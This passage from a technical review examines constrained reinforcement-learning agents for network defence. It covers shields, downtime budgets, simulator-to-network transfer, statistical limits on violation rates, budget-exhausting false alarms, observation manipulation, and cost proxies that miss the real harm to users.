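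This also casts some doubt on the calculation that downtime overshoots are limited to four reimages, since it assumes the guard works as described. Only the records of individual episodes, which Silva offers on request, could confirm the calculation.

### Which component deserves the credit

Silva credits the explicit constraints (the multipliers and guard together), and the evidence supports this for downtime. MAPPO-GAT and the constrained baseline have the same encoder and critic, and adding the constraints cut reimages from 355.4 to 15.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

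The results do not separate the effects of the two constraints, because no version of the system has only one of them. The guard can bring the total down to 54 or less without any learning. Something else must explain the further drop to 15.5, and the downtime multiplier is an unlikely cause. The multiplier falls whenever a batch averages fewer than 50 reimages, so at 15.5 it would soon return to zero. The limit of 10 unjustified reimages may explain the drop. A policy that reimages without regard to alerts would soon reach that limit, and the guard would then reject every further reimage without a visible alert. Such a policy would end most episodes with slightly more than ten reimages, much like the baseline's averages of 10.1 to 15.5.

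There is little evidence that the other components help. MAPPO had better worst-case returns with the graph network than with the plain one (−5,864 against −6,226), but its mean was slightly lower, and the plain version was run only once. Adding the screen, the memory, the budget inputs and the CVaR term to the constraints coincided with three times as many reimages, more violations and a lower return. Silva acknowledges that combining the parts does not automatically improve on the simpler baseline.

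Two short tests of single components do not show whether either component helps. One version of the full system could hand over to a human when the policy's confidence was low, and the other used the screening formula. Each was tested for 30 episodes, and the results were identical, with a return of −7,901 and violations in 10% of episodes. The confidence threshold was zero, so the handover never took place.

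Silva lists further limits. An organisation would have to replace the cost proxies with its own measurements. The multipliers control the average cost, not the probability of a violation, so the observed violation rates are not guaranteed. The networks differ in size, which affects comparisons between encoders. Replacing a proposed action can bias the policy's training. Silva leaves to future work a test of separate versions with only the guard, only the multipliers, only the CVaR term and only the screen, which would show which of them accounts for the results.

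## Exploration on a live network

An agent that stays within its budget after training has usually exceeded it many times during training. In a simulator this harms nobody, but on a live network every overrun is a real outage or a missed uptime target.

### Violations while learning

Early training carries the most risk. The Lagrange multiplier usually starts at or near zero and rises only after a batch of episodes exceeds the budget. With a budget of 50 reimages per episode and eight episodes per batch, an untrained agent that averages 355 reimages would run all eight episodes at about seven times the budget before the first correction. Starting with a high multiplier avoids this, but the agent may then learn to do nothing and collect no data on the actions it avoids.

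A cost critic also starts with arbitrary predictions, which improve only for actions the agent has tried. If the agent has never reimaged the payroll database, a shield that relies on the critic may classify that action as harmless. Exploration makes the agent likely to try such actions.

If 1% of episodes exceed the budget throughout 5,000 episodes of learning, the expected total is 50 breaches, and the chance of none is negligible. In practice the rate tends to start high and fall. If the agent exceeds the budget in half of the first 500 episodes and in 0.1% of the rest, the expected total is about 255, even though the finished policy's violation rate is only 0.1%. Even the methods proven safe during training limit only the rate per episode, so breaches still accumulate.

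Learning on one live network would also be slow. If a step of CAGE Challenge 4 lasted one minute, 5,000 episodes would take nearly five years. The agent would also need real intruders to train against.

### Four stages before full deployment

A cautious operator can move an agent towards a live network in stages, with most of the learning in the first two.

| Stage | What the operator learns | What can go wrong | Role of shields, budgets and CVaR |
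|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Which policies work against modelled attacks | The policy exploits errors in the simulator | Compute the shield; train with budgets and a CVaR term |
| Emulated copy | How long actions take, how often they fail, which alerts attacks cause | The copy lacks real users and unfamiliar attacks | Correct the shield's model; convert costs into minutes; measure violation rates and tails |
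| Recommendations only | How the agent reacts to real alerts | Nobody sees what its actions would have done | Count the actions the shield would block and the budget they would use |
| A few live actions | How the actions affect real users | Real outages | Enforce a short list of actions and a hard cut-off on total cost; the data are too few to estimate CVaR |

An emulated copy of a network runs real software on virtual machines or containers, whereas a simulator only calculates what would happen. Some researchers call an emulated copy a digital twin.

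### Building a simulator from measurements

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, use an emulated copy to make the simulator more accurate. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, presents the current version of the method as an open-source platform. In the 2022 study it worked as follows:

1. They built a copy of a network with 31 components, including web servers, databases and an intrusion detection system. Scripted clients used its services.
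2. They ran scripted attacks and recorded alerts and login attempts over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about a week in total.
3. From these records they estimated how likely each number of alerts and logins was with and without an intrusion. Engineers call this step system identification.
4. They trained a policy for 10,000 episodes in a simulator that drew its alerts from those estimates.
5. They tested the policy in the copy, where its decisions ran as real commands. The defender could revoke user certificates, block suspicious addresses and finally block all incoming traffic.

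If the test goes well, the operator can deploy the policy. Otherwise, the operator collects more data and repeats the process. The simulator is necessary because an attack or a reconfiguration can take several minutes in the copy but only milliseconds in the simulator.

The policies did somewhat better in the simulator than in the copy. Hammar found the same small gap in tests on four kinds of task, including when to recover a compromised server. Both papers show the gap only in charts of reward and similar measures, with no number in the text. The evidence from the copy is also thin, because Hammar and Stadler ran only five episodes there for each evaluation, compared with 500 in the simulator. Five episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 45%.

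The estimates also depend on which attacks the researchers run. Two of the three scripted attackers were stealthy enough that the alerts they triggered mostly looked like normal activity. The policies trained against them were more likely to respond before any intrusion had begun, which would needlessly disrupt users on a live network.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a larger gap from the original CybORG paper, in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator.

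### How much a wrong simulator matters

Hammar proves a limit on how far a policy's expected return in the simulator can differ from its return on the real system:

difference ≤ αγβ / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor. α is an upper limit, for every state and action, on the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. If the simulator's failure rate for a reimage is half a percentage point too low, its success rate is half a point too high, and the sum is 0.01. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99β. No policy's return can exceed 100β in magnitude, so the bound is barely informative even with this small error.

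The bound covers the worst case, so Hammar also measured the effect of simulator errors. A parameter that governs the attacker's chance of success was 0.01 in the copy. Hammar trained policies in simulators with other values and tested them in the copy. Small errors noticeably changed the simulator's predictions of performance, but the policies did almost equally well in the copy. A slightly wrong simulator can therefore be good enough for training a policy but not for deciding whether to approve it. The test measured reward, but forecasts of downtime could easily be wrong in the same way.

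### Learning inside the emulated copy

Du and Kiekintveld train an agent directly in an emulated network instead of a hand-built simulator. The network, which their paper calls "operational", has no real attackers or users. Its eight machines run real services, and scripts imitate people who browse, transfer files and query databases. If the agent isolates a machine, those scripted users lose their connection.

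The agent learns a model of the network from recorded episodes and does most of its practice inside that model. Training took three days on eight copies of the network, enough time for roughly 4,000 episodes of about eight minutes each. At a violation rate of 1%, even this relatively efficient method would cause about 40 violations.

The agent lost 48 points on average against a cautious attacker, compared with 102 for the better of two standard learning methods. The loss combines attack damage with disruption to users, so it does not show how often users were cut off. Du and Kiekintveld also report that the agent sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while it was unsure which type of attacker it faced.

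Training on the testbed relied on things that a live network lacks. Between episodes, software restored all eight machines from saved copies in 35 to 90 seconds. The training program also had access to what the attacker was actually doing. Hammar and Stadler point out that the exact reward can't be computed after deployment because it depends on the hidden state. A live agent could count its reimages but often could not determine whether they had stopped an intruder. If it were trained only on what it could measure, it might learn to do nothing.

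### What makes a copy realistic

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between training and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from reducing the network to the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning algorithm needs, so it remains even if a perfect copy of every server closes the virtualisation gap.

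A common modelling error is to give the agent "magic" observations, which contain information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as whether a host is compromised. An agent trained this way may fail once it has to rely on alerts. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the output of real detection tools and including variable action times, overlapping events and attackers that change strategy.

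Realistic simulated users matter most for availability. Without them, an agent may learn to defend the network by disrupting normal traffic, because nothing in its training measures the harm. Hicks and colleagues suggest checking the simulated users' behaviour against real logs.

Even a realistic copy may record events differently from the live network. *ARENA* (2026), which concerns defence agents based on language models, warns that an agent trained on one log format can miss the same attack in another. An observer may be unable to tell whether the log format or a poor policy caused the failure.

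### How far published tests have gone

There appears to be no published case of a response agent being trained with reinforcement learning on a production network. Hammar did not even test trained policies on one, "for safety and operational reasons".

The closest work uses emulated networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) lists a few earlier projects that both trained and tested agents in such networks, all of which had fewer than ten hosts. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a test system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The transfer had some success but needed a lot of engineering.

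Nyberg and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines. For two hours, an automated attacker tried to take over the machines while scripted users worked on them. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on that simulator, calls a test in an emulated network a major piece of work with little precedent.

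One of the trained agents consistently had lower total costs than hand-written rules and kept the attacker from reaching its goal. The rules also stopped the attack, but they responded to every alert and caused far more disruption. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task and had the lowest costs, because they handled false alarms better than the agents. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach still needs significant work before it is practical.

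### Recommendations, then a few live actions

In the third stage, the agent reads live alerts and recommends actions, but staff decide what to do. The operator learns the real false-alarm rates, which can improve the simulator, and how many reimages the agent would order in a month.

That count can mislead. If the agent recommends reimaging a server and the staff decline, the server still looks suspicious, so the agent may repeat the recommendation at every step, and one reimage could be counted 50 times. The records also contain no failed reimages or user complaints, because the recommended actions were not carried out.

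The first live actions should be easy to undo and affect only unimportant machines. For example, the agent might be allowed to isolate a staff laptop for up to 30 minutes, after which a shield reconnects it. A hard cut-off can stop the agent well before it uses up the organisation's downtime allowance. A Lagrange multiplier can't provide this protection because it changes the agent's behaviour only through further training.

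Restricting the actions can itself cause problems. A policy that has learned to isolate a machine and then reimage it may leave the machine isolated if reimaging is forbidden. The operator should retrain the policy in the simulator with the same restrictions. It is also safer to keep the live policy frozen, train a new version offline on its records, and put that version through the earlier stages again.

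### How many clean episodes are enough

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If there were some violations, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%.

| Violations | Episodes | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
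| 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 0 | 12 | 22% |
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 600 | 1.05% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Silva's constrained baseline exceeded the downtime budget in two of 600 episodes in the main results and in none of 120 on new networks. The two-sided 95% interval for the violation rate in the main results has an upper limit of 1.2%. The upper limit for the new networks is higher, even though they had no violations, because that test had far fewer episodes. Showing with one-sided 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations, or about 4,700 with one.

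At 8 hours and 20 minutes per episode, 3,000 episodes would take nearly three years on one network, or about three and a half months on ten emulated copies. With a monthly uptime target, each episode lasts a month, so 3,000 episodes would take 250 years. A year of live operation without a violation rules out only monthly violation rates above 22%.

These limits assume that the episodes are independent, the policy does not change, and the test has the same mix of attacks, users and machines as the live network. Silva's 600 episodes probably came from policies that were still learning, so they are weaker evidence about any finished policy than they appear in the table. A simulator can run 3,000 episodes quickly, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulated network.

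Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. A policy with a true violation rate of 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 120 episodes without a violation. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes and can be deployed is about 64%. The final test should therefore use new episodes and include only the policy the team has already chosen.

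### Fallback, rollback and approval

A fallback takes over when the agent has no acceptable action, its budget runs out or its monitoring data stop arriving. One design from control engineering checks that the fallback will work before it is needed. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes it for a pendulum that has to stay upright. Before the agent acts, software simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps under a simple backup controller. The agent may take the action only if the backup could then keep the pendulum within its limits.

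For a network, the backup could be the organisation's existing playbook. The agent could isolate a server only if following the playbook afterwards could still keep enough machines in service. Checking this again requires a model of what the attacker might do in the meantime. Doing nothing as the backup is simpler and protects the budget, but it leaves the intruder in place.

Rollback means undoing an action. Staff can lift a firewall block or reconnect an isolated laptop in moments, but they can't undo a reimage without a saved copy of the machine. Restoring that copy also deletes whatever users have done since it was saved, and may bring the intruder back. Rollback can end an outage, but the minutes already lost still count against the budget.

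Human approval prevents some outages but delays the response. Suppose one alert in five is real, a reimage takes five minutes and a review takes ten. Without review, five alerts cause five reimages and 25 minutes of downtime. With a reviewer who is always right, they cause one reimage and five minutes of downtime, but the real intruder gets ten more minutes. In CAGE Challenge 4, with one-minute steps, removing a process finishes only one minute before the fastest attack, so even a one-minute review eliminates that margin.

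Isolating the machine during the review stops the intruder from spreading, but it can cause more downtime than it prevents. Five ten-minute isolations and one reimage would take the payroll database offline for 55 minutes, more than twice as long as reimaging it on every alert. Isolation during review is better suited to laptops.

Nyberg and colleagues' result partly supports human review, since their operators handled false alarms better than the agents did. But those operators ran the whole defence themselves, which is a different task from judging an agent's proposals one at a time, perhaps at night and in large numbers.

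### Policies that depend on a shield

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. A post-shield replaces harmful actions the agent proposes with safe ones, so the agent never experiences the harm. A pre-shield prevents the agent from trying forbidden actions, so the agent has no reliable estimate of their effects. If the shield fails, or someone turns it off during an emergency, the agent may choose those actions.

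*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* tested whether trained agents depended on their safety filter by running them with and without it, in 880 experiments on the pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. Some agents did much worse without the filter, while others trained in the same way did not. The difference was due to the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Dependence was more common with on-policy methods, which learn only from the actions of the current policy. Silva's agents use one of these methods, PPO.

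*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar result for other control tasks, where a reward designed to encourage stability could not replace the shield. By contrast, Carr and colleagues found that their agents stayed safe after the shield was switched off. None of these experiments involved a computer network, so they show that a risk exists but not how common it would be in network defence.

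Because the outcome varies with the seed, an operator has to test the particular policy that will be deployed. The operator should run it on the emulated copy with the shield on and then off, and can also record how often the shield intervenes. If the shield replaces a policy's proposed actions hundreds of times a day, the policy may be unsafe to run without it, even if its safety record is perfect.

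## Attackers, changing networks and mismeasured costs

A policy that passes all its tests can still fail in operation if attackers behave differently than they did in the tests, if the network contains different machines, or if the measured cost does not match the harm to the organisation.

### Spending the budget on false alarms

An attacker can try to use up a defender's limited supply of reimages. Suppose an agent has Silva's budget of 50 reimages per episode of CAGE Challenge 4 and reimages a server whenever it sees an alert there.

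1. From the first step, the intruder causes a false alarm in one zone every five steps.
2. The agent responds to each with a Restore, which takes five steps. By step 250 it has used all 50.
3. At step 300 the intruder takes over the payroll database and disrupts it.
4. The hard cap forbids another reimage. The agent can still remove processes that monitoring has flagged, but if monitoring missed one, the intruder stays.

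One more reimage would have taken the database down for five steps, but without it the database may be unusable for the remaining 200. The episode still meets the downtime budget, which counts only downtime from the defender's own reimages. Silva's separate limit on unjustified reimages does not help either, because every reimage here follows an alert.

No published test appears to have measured this kind of exhaustion. Silva's adaptive attacker comes closest, but the results include only returns. There is better evidence that false alarms alone can make a defender cause a lot of disruption. In the tests by Nyberg and colleagues, adding ordinary users raised the disruption caused by hand-written rules from 3,790 to 8,046 points against an attacker heading for the payroll machine. Damage from the attack also rose, from 931 to 1,479, possibly because the attacker gained time while the defender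 dealt with false alarms. A second attacker, which explored more widely, set off alerts by scanning staff machines even when it could not capture them.

The effect was larger in simulation. *The MAL Simulator* reports that the rules lost 6,147 points with perfect alerts and 61,653 when 1% of observations were wrong, or about three per step. An agent trained with such errors did only slightly better, losing 60,355.

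### When uptime and containment conflict

Suppose an operator requires the agent to reimage every server that may be compromised and never to exceed 50 reimages. If the attacker can cause more than 50 alarms that look like real intrusions, no policy can meet both requirements. Computing a shield for both requirements would reveal the conflict before deployment, but only if the shield's model included false alarms.

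The agent can hold some of the budget in reserve. An allowance of ten reimages per 100 steps would leave the agent in the example without reimages for 50 steps at a time, instead of for the last 250 steps. The attacker could still wait for each gap. A reserve that the agent may use only after finding stronger evidence is harder to exhaust. If investigation identifies 90% of the provoked alarms as false, the 100 alarms in a full episode lead to about ten reimages. But each investigation takes two steps, which is too slow against the fastest attack.

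Requiring evidence before a disruptive action also fails if the attacker can fake that evidence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an extra condition on disruptive actions cannot increase the rate of needless responses under normal conditions. The paper adds that this is not a worst-case guarantee when someone manipulates the monitoring data.

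Another option is to refer doubtful cases to a person. The table shows attack damage and disruption in Nyberg and colleagues' tests with ordinary users present, including results for the five people who took part.

| Defender | Directed attacker: damage / disruption | Exploring attacker: damage / disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,883 / 0 | 10,875 / 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 1,479 / 8,046 | 2,050 / 10,107 |
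| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 / 4,157 | 3,032 / 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 / 815 | 1,806 / 1,069 |

Human defenders caused about a fifth as much disruption as the agent. But against the directed attacker, doing nothing had a slightly lower total cost than even the human defence. Handling false alarms well therefore also means recognising when a response would do more harm than the intrusion.

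An attacker can also overload the reviewers by triggering alarms. At ten minutes per review, 50 alarms take one person 500 minutes, the length of a CAGE Challenge 4 episode if each step lasts one minute.

A critical host can have its own limit, such as five reimages for the payroll database, so that alarms on other hosts cannot use it up. But an attacker who can trigger alerts on the database then needs to provoke only five reimages to exhaust its allowance. The conflict between limiting reimages and removing intruders is also greatest on critical hosts, because both intrusions and reimages do the most harm there.

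Combining these measures makes the budget harder to exhaust, but the organisation still has to decide in advance which requirement to relax. One reasonable rule would let staff approve a reimage beyond the cap when they expect the intruder to cause a longer outage than the reimage would.

Budgets are the most exposed to an attacker who provokes false alarms, because each alarm can use up part of the budget. Shields are vulnerable if the attacker exceeds the limits assumed in their model. A CVaR estimate from scripted attacks may be far too low for an attacker who deliberately causes the worst outcomes. To test for budget exhaustion, an evaluator can train a simulated attacker to provoke as many reimages as possible and then begin a real intrusion. The evaluator should record how long the intruder remains after the budget runs out, along with the usual violation rate.

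### Manipulated observations

An attacker may be able to mislead a defender by altering what the policy observes without changing the actual state of the system, for example by causing false alarms. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of attack on simulated robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They trained policies with a Lagrange multiplier until costs were close to zero, froze the policies, and made small changes to their observations. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 50 episodes per run.

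In one task, a car earned reward for speed and incurred a cost if it broke a speed limit or crossed a boundary. Manipulation raised its average cost from 0.16 to 184. Its reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought the policy had improved.

If breaking the limit can bring more reward, any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the best safe policy's expected cost exactly equals the limit. Such a policy has no margin for errors in its observations.

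Training on manipulated observations helped. The table shows results for one version of this training on all six tasks. For each task, it gives the worst average cost among three types of manipulation.

| Task | Standard policy, normal | Standard policy, manipulated | Hardened policy, manipulated | Reward given up in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone, running | 0 | 79 | 13.5 | 24% |
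| Ant, running | 1.3 | 121 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 81 | 9.0 | 35% |

Later work found limits to this kind of protection. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, argue that earlier defences treat the manipulation at each step as independent and are inadequate against manipulation that builds up over time. Their training method reduced costs under such attacks by a factor of up to 190.77 across four tasks. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that the adversarial training they tested protected inconsistently.

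These numbers do not apply to networks, because a robot's sensor reading can shift slightly, whereas an alert is usually either present or absent. But a shield that relies on alerts has the same weakness when those alerts are false. A count of the agent's own actions is more robust, since false alerts do not change how many reimages the agent has already ordered.

An evaluator can test for this weakness by altering the alerts in an emulated copy of the network and measuring costs from a source the attacker cannot change. Hicks and colleagues mention an early training environment, FARLAND, in which the attacker manipulates the defender's observations.

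### When the network changes

Organisations add machines, move services and install new software, and each change can make a model out of date. In the five-host game, an intruder can reach the backup server only through the database. Once the database is Destroyed, the intruder cannot spread from it, so the shield may let the defender leave the backup connected. If an administrator then links the workstation directly to the backup, the shield's table would still list leaving the backup connected as safe, even though an intruder on the workstation could reach the backup in one move and break the rule.

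A cost critic can become wrong without any visible change in the network. Suppose a company moves its login service to an old file server. Reimaging that server used to inconvenience a few people but now locks everyone out. If the observations do not record which services a machine runs, the critic predicts the same cost as before. A CVaR estimate has the same problem.

Nyberg and colleagues removed randomly chosen machines from their network and found no significant effect on any defender. Their agents represent the network as a set of related objects, so they can handle different numbers of machines without retraining. Changing the attacker's strategy had the largest effect. In *The MAL Simulator*, all the defenders did worse against a learned attacker they had not met in training, possibly because it tended to take a faster route with fewer observable steps.

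### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An agent could watch for signs that its training no longer applies. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built such a monitor for the second CAGE challenge. They used two scripted attackers, one that takes over each part of the network before moving on and one that goes straight for the key server.

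For each attacker, the researchers ran a trained defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and recorded one million transitions, each consisting of a state, the defender's action and the next state. A state has 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. A probabilistic neural network then works much like a lookup table. Given the previous state and action, it lists the next states seen in the records and how often each occurred. The monitor flags a transition if the new state is missing from the list or its probability is at or below a threshold.

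The table shows how many of 1,000 test episodes had at least one flag when the attacker was the same as in the training data. These flags are false alarms.

| Threshold | Methodical attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the probability is a transition's share of the million records, a threshold of 0.00001 flags any transition seen ten times or fewer. Almost every episode evidently contains at least one rare but normal event, so Samaddar and colleagues chose a threshold of zero, which flags only transitions that never appeared in the records.

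They then had the attacker switch from the methodical strategy to the direct one at a random step. The monitor flagged the switch at the next step. The agent restored the affected machine and changed to a policy trained against the direct attacker, after which the monitor raised at most two flags per episode. Changing the policy without restoring the machine worked less well, because the network had reached states that were unfamiliar to the new policy too.

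In another test, they removed the policy and records for the direct attacker, so the agent did not know that attacker's strategy. The monitor again detected the switch promptly, but it flagged many more transitions per episode because the agent had no suitable policy to change to.

Samaddar and colleagues' monitor detected a switch between two quite different scripted attackers in a simulator, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the method can assure safety. The network never changed, and adding a machine would lengthen the 52-bit states and require new records. The monitor would miss the relocated login service if the observed bits stayed the same, and it would miss an attacker whose actions produce only familiar transitions.

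### After a detection

Restoring a machine after every flag also causes downtime. At one minute per step, a month contains 432 episodes of 100 steps. The methodical attacker's false-alarm rate of 1.5% would therefore lead to at least six or seven needless restores a month. If each takes five minutes and all affect the same service, they use about 32 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target. An unknown attacker would trigger many more flags, so restoring after each one could also use up the downtime budget.

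A flag means that the situation is unfamiliar, not necessarily dangerous. A cautious agent would notify staff, collect more evidence and limit itself to actions that are easy to undo. It would keep its hard caps but stop relying on its critic to justify costly actions. If the flags continued, control would pass to the organisation's playbook or its staff. The operator could then update the model, recompute the shield, and retrain and retest the policy.

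Network changes affect shields most, because one missing link can void a guarantee that was meant to hold at every step. An evaluator can test for this by adding machines, moving services and introducing unfamiliar attackers in an emulated copy of the network, without updating the agent. The evaluator should record violations, how long the monitor takes to detect each change, and any changes it misses.

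### What a count of reimages leaves out

The third assumption, that the measured cost matches the real harm, can fail even if the attacker and network are as expected. Suppose the payroll system needs its web server, authentication server and database, and each takes five minutes to reimage. Reimaging them one after another takes payroll down for 15 minutes, while reimaging them together takes it down for five. But if there are two interchangeable web servers, reimaging those one at a time causes no outage, while reimaging both together causes a five-minute outage. A cost based on the number of reimages is the same whether the servers are reimaged together or one at a time.

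Cadet and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to the work users need to do. It starts with the servers a workflow depends on and gives each a cost for every goal that its disruption affects. The loss of resilience over a period is

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ × cost(i, j)

where i is a goal (confidentiality, availability or integrity), wᵢ is its weight, j is a server and nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupted that server. Dividing by the largest possible loss gives a number between 0 and 1.

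They tested five defenders in an extended version of the second CAGE challenge. The table gives the average number of successful disruptions over 100 episodes.

| Defender | Disruptions |
|---|---|
| Only monitors | 964 |
| Restores machines by a simple rule | 837 |
| Trained with PPO | 99 |
| Also investigates, then must respond to any sign of compromise | 29 |
| Also places decoys in advance | 2 |

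The resilience measure ranked the defenders in the same order, but it added information about timing and severity. For the plain PPO agent, the loss peaked at about 0.4 in 16% of attacks, twice the peak of the overall average. The weights can also change how serious an attack looks. The same web server disruptions produced a larger loss when availability had a weight of 0.8 instead of one third.

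The measure leaves out outages that the defender causes. The training reward subtracts a point for each Restore, but the resilience formula includes only the attacker's disruptions. The table below compares the measures over 100 steps. It assumes equal weights and costs of 1, and that disrupting the web server affects availability and integrity but not confidentiality.

| Event | Reimages | Loss of resilience | Steps without payroll |
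|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker disrupts the web server for 30 steps | 0 | 0.20 | 30 |
| Defender reimages the database six times | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Defender blocks the staff's zone for 30 steps | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Defender reimages one of two web servers six times | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure matches what users experience. In the third case, the action log contains two firewall changes, one to impose the block and one to lift it. This is well within Silva's budget of 20, but staff cannot use payroll for 30 steps. Counting every step when a server is unavailable, whatever the cause, would correct the second case. Correcting the other two would also require information about network routes and spare servers.

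Setting a budget on a poor measure of disruption can make the measure worse. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If the budget counts only reimages, training rewards the agent for switching to other disruptive actions, such as long blocks.

A poor measure affects CVaR most because CVaR depends on identifying the worst episodes. Suppose the measure is the number of reimages, and one reimage fails and leaves the database down for six hours. That episode has a count of 1, so it ranks among the best. An agent that minimises the CVaR of this count would learn to avoid episodes with many short reimages, while the six-hour outage would hardly affect its training.

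The most direct test of the cost proxy is to have scripted users log in and submit a time sheet every minute, and compare their failures with the action log. Episodes that meet the budget while many users fail show where the proxy is wrong. This test is easier to run on a live network than an exact measure of security. The count of compromised hosts that Bates and colleagues use, for example, requires information only a simulator has.

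### Approval, evidence and reporting

Some duties have no natural unit of cost. A shield can block a firewall change until an approval exists, but it cannot check whether the person who approved the change understood it. A manager could approve all of the next year's changes in advance, and the count of unapproved changes would stay at zero.

Reimaging can also destroy evidence of how an intruder got in and what data they took. The organisation could require the disk to be copied first and use a shield to enforce that rule, but copying would lengthen each outage. A record that a copy exists does not prove that the copy is complete or unaltered.

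Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Software can check the deadline, but a person still has to assess the risk and explain what happened.

Learned policies make such explanations harder. Nyberg and colleagues could analyse their agents' actions but could not directly interpret their policies. They trained a decision tree to imitate one agent, but the tree did not fully represent that agent's policy. They also warn that a single cost figure may not capture what users and operators need.

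For duties like these, an audit exercise is more informative than violation rates. Using only the agent's records and the preserved evidence, an auditor tries to reconstruct an incident, including who approved each action and why the agent proposed it. Any question the auditor cannot answer points to a gap that the agent's cost figures would not reveal.
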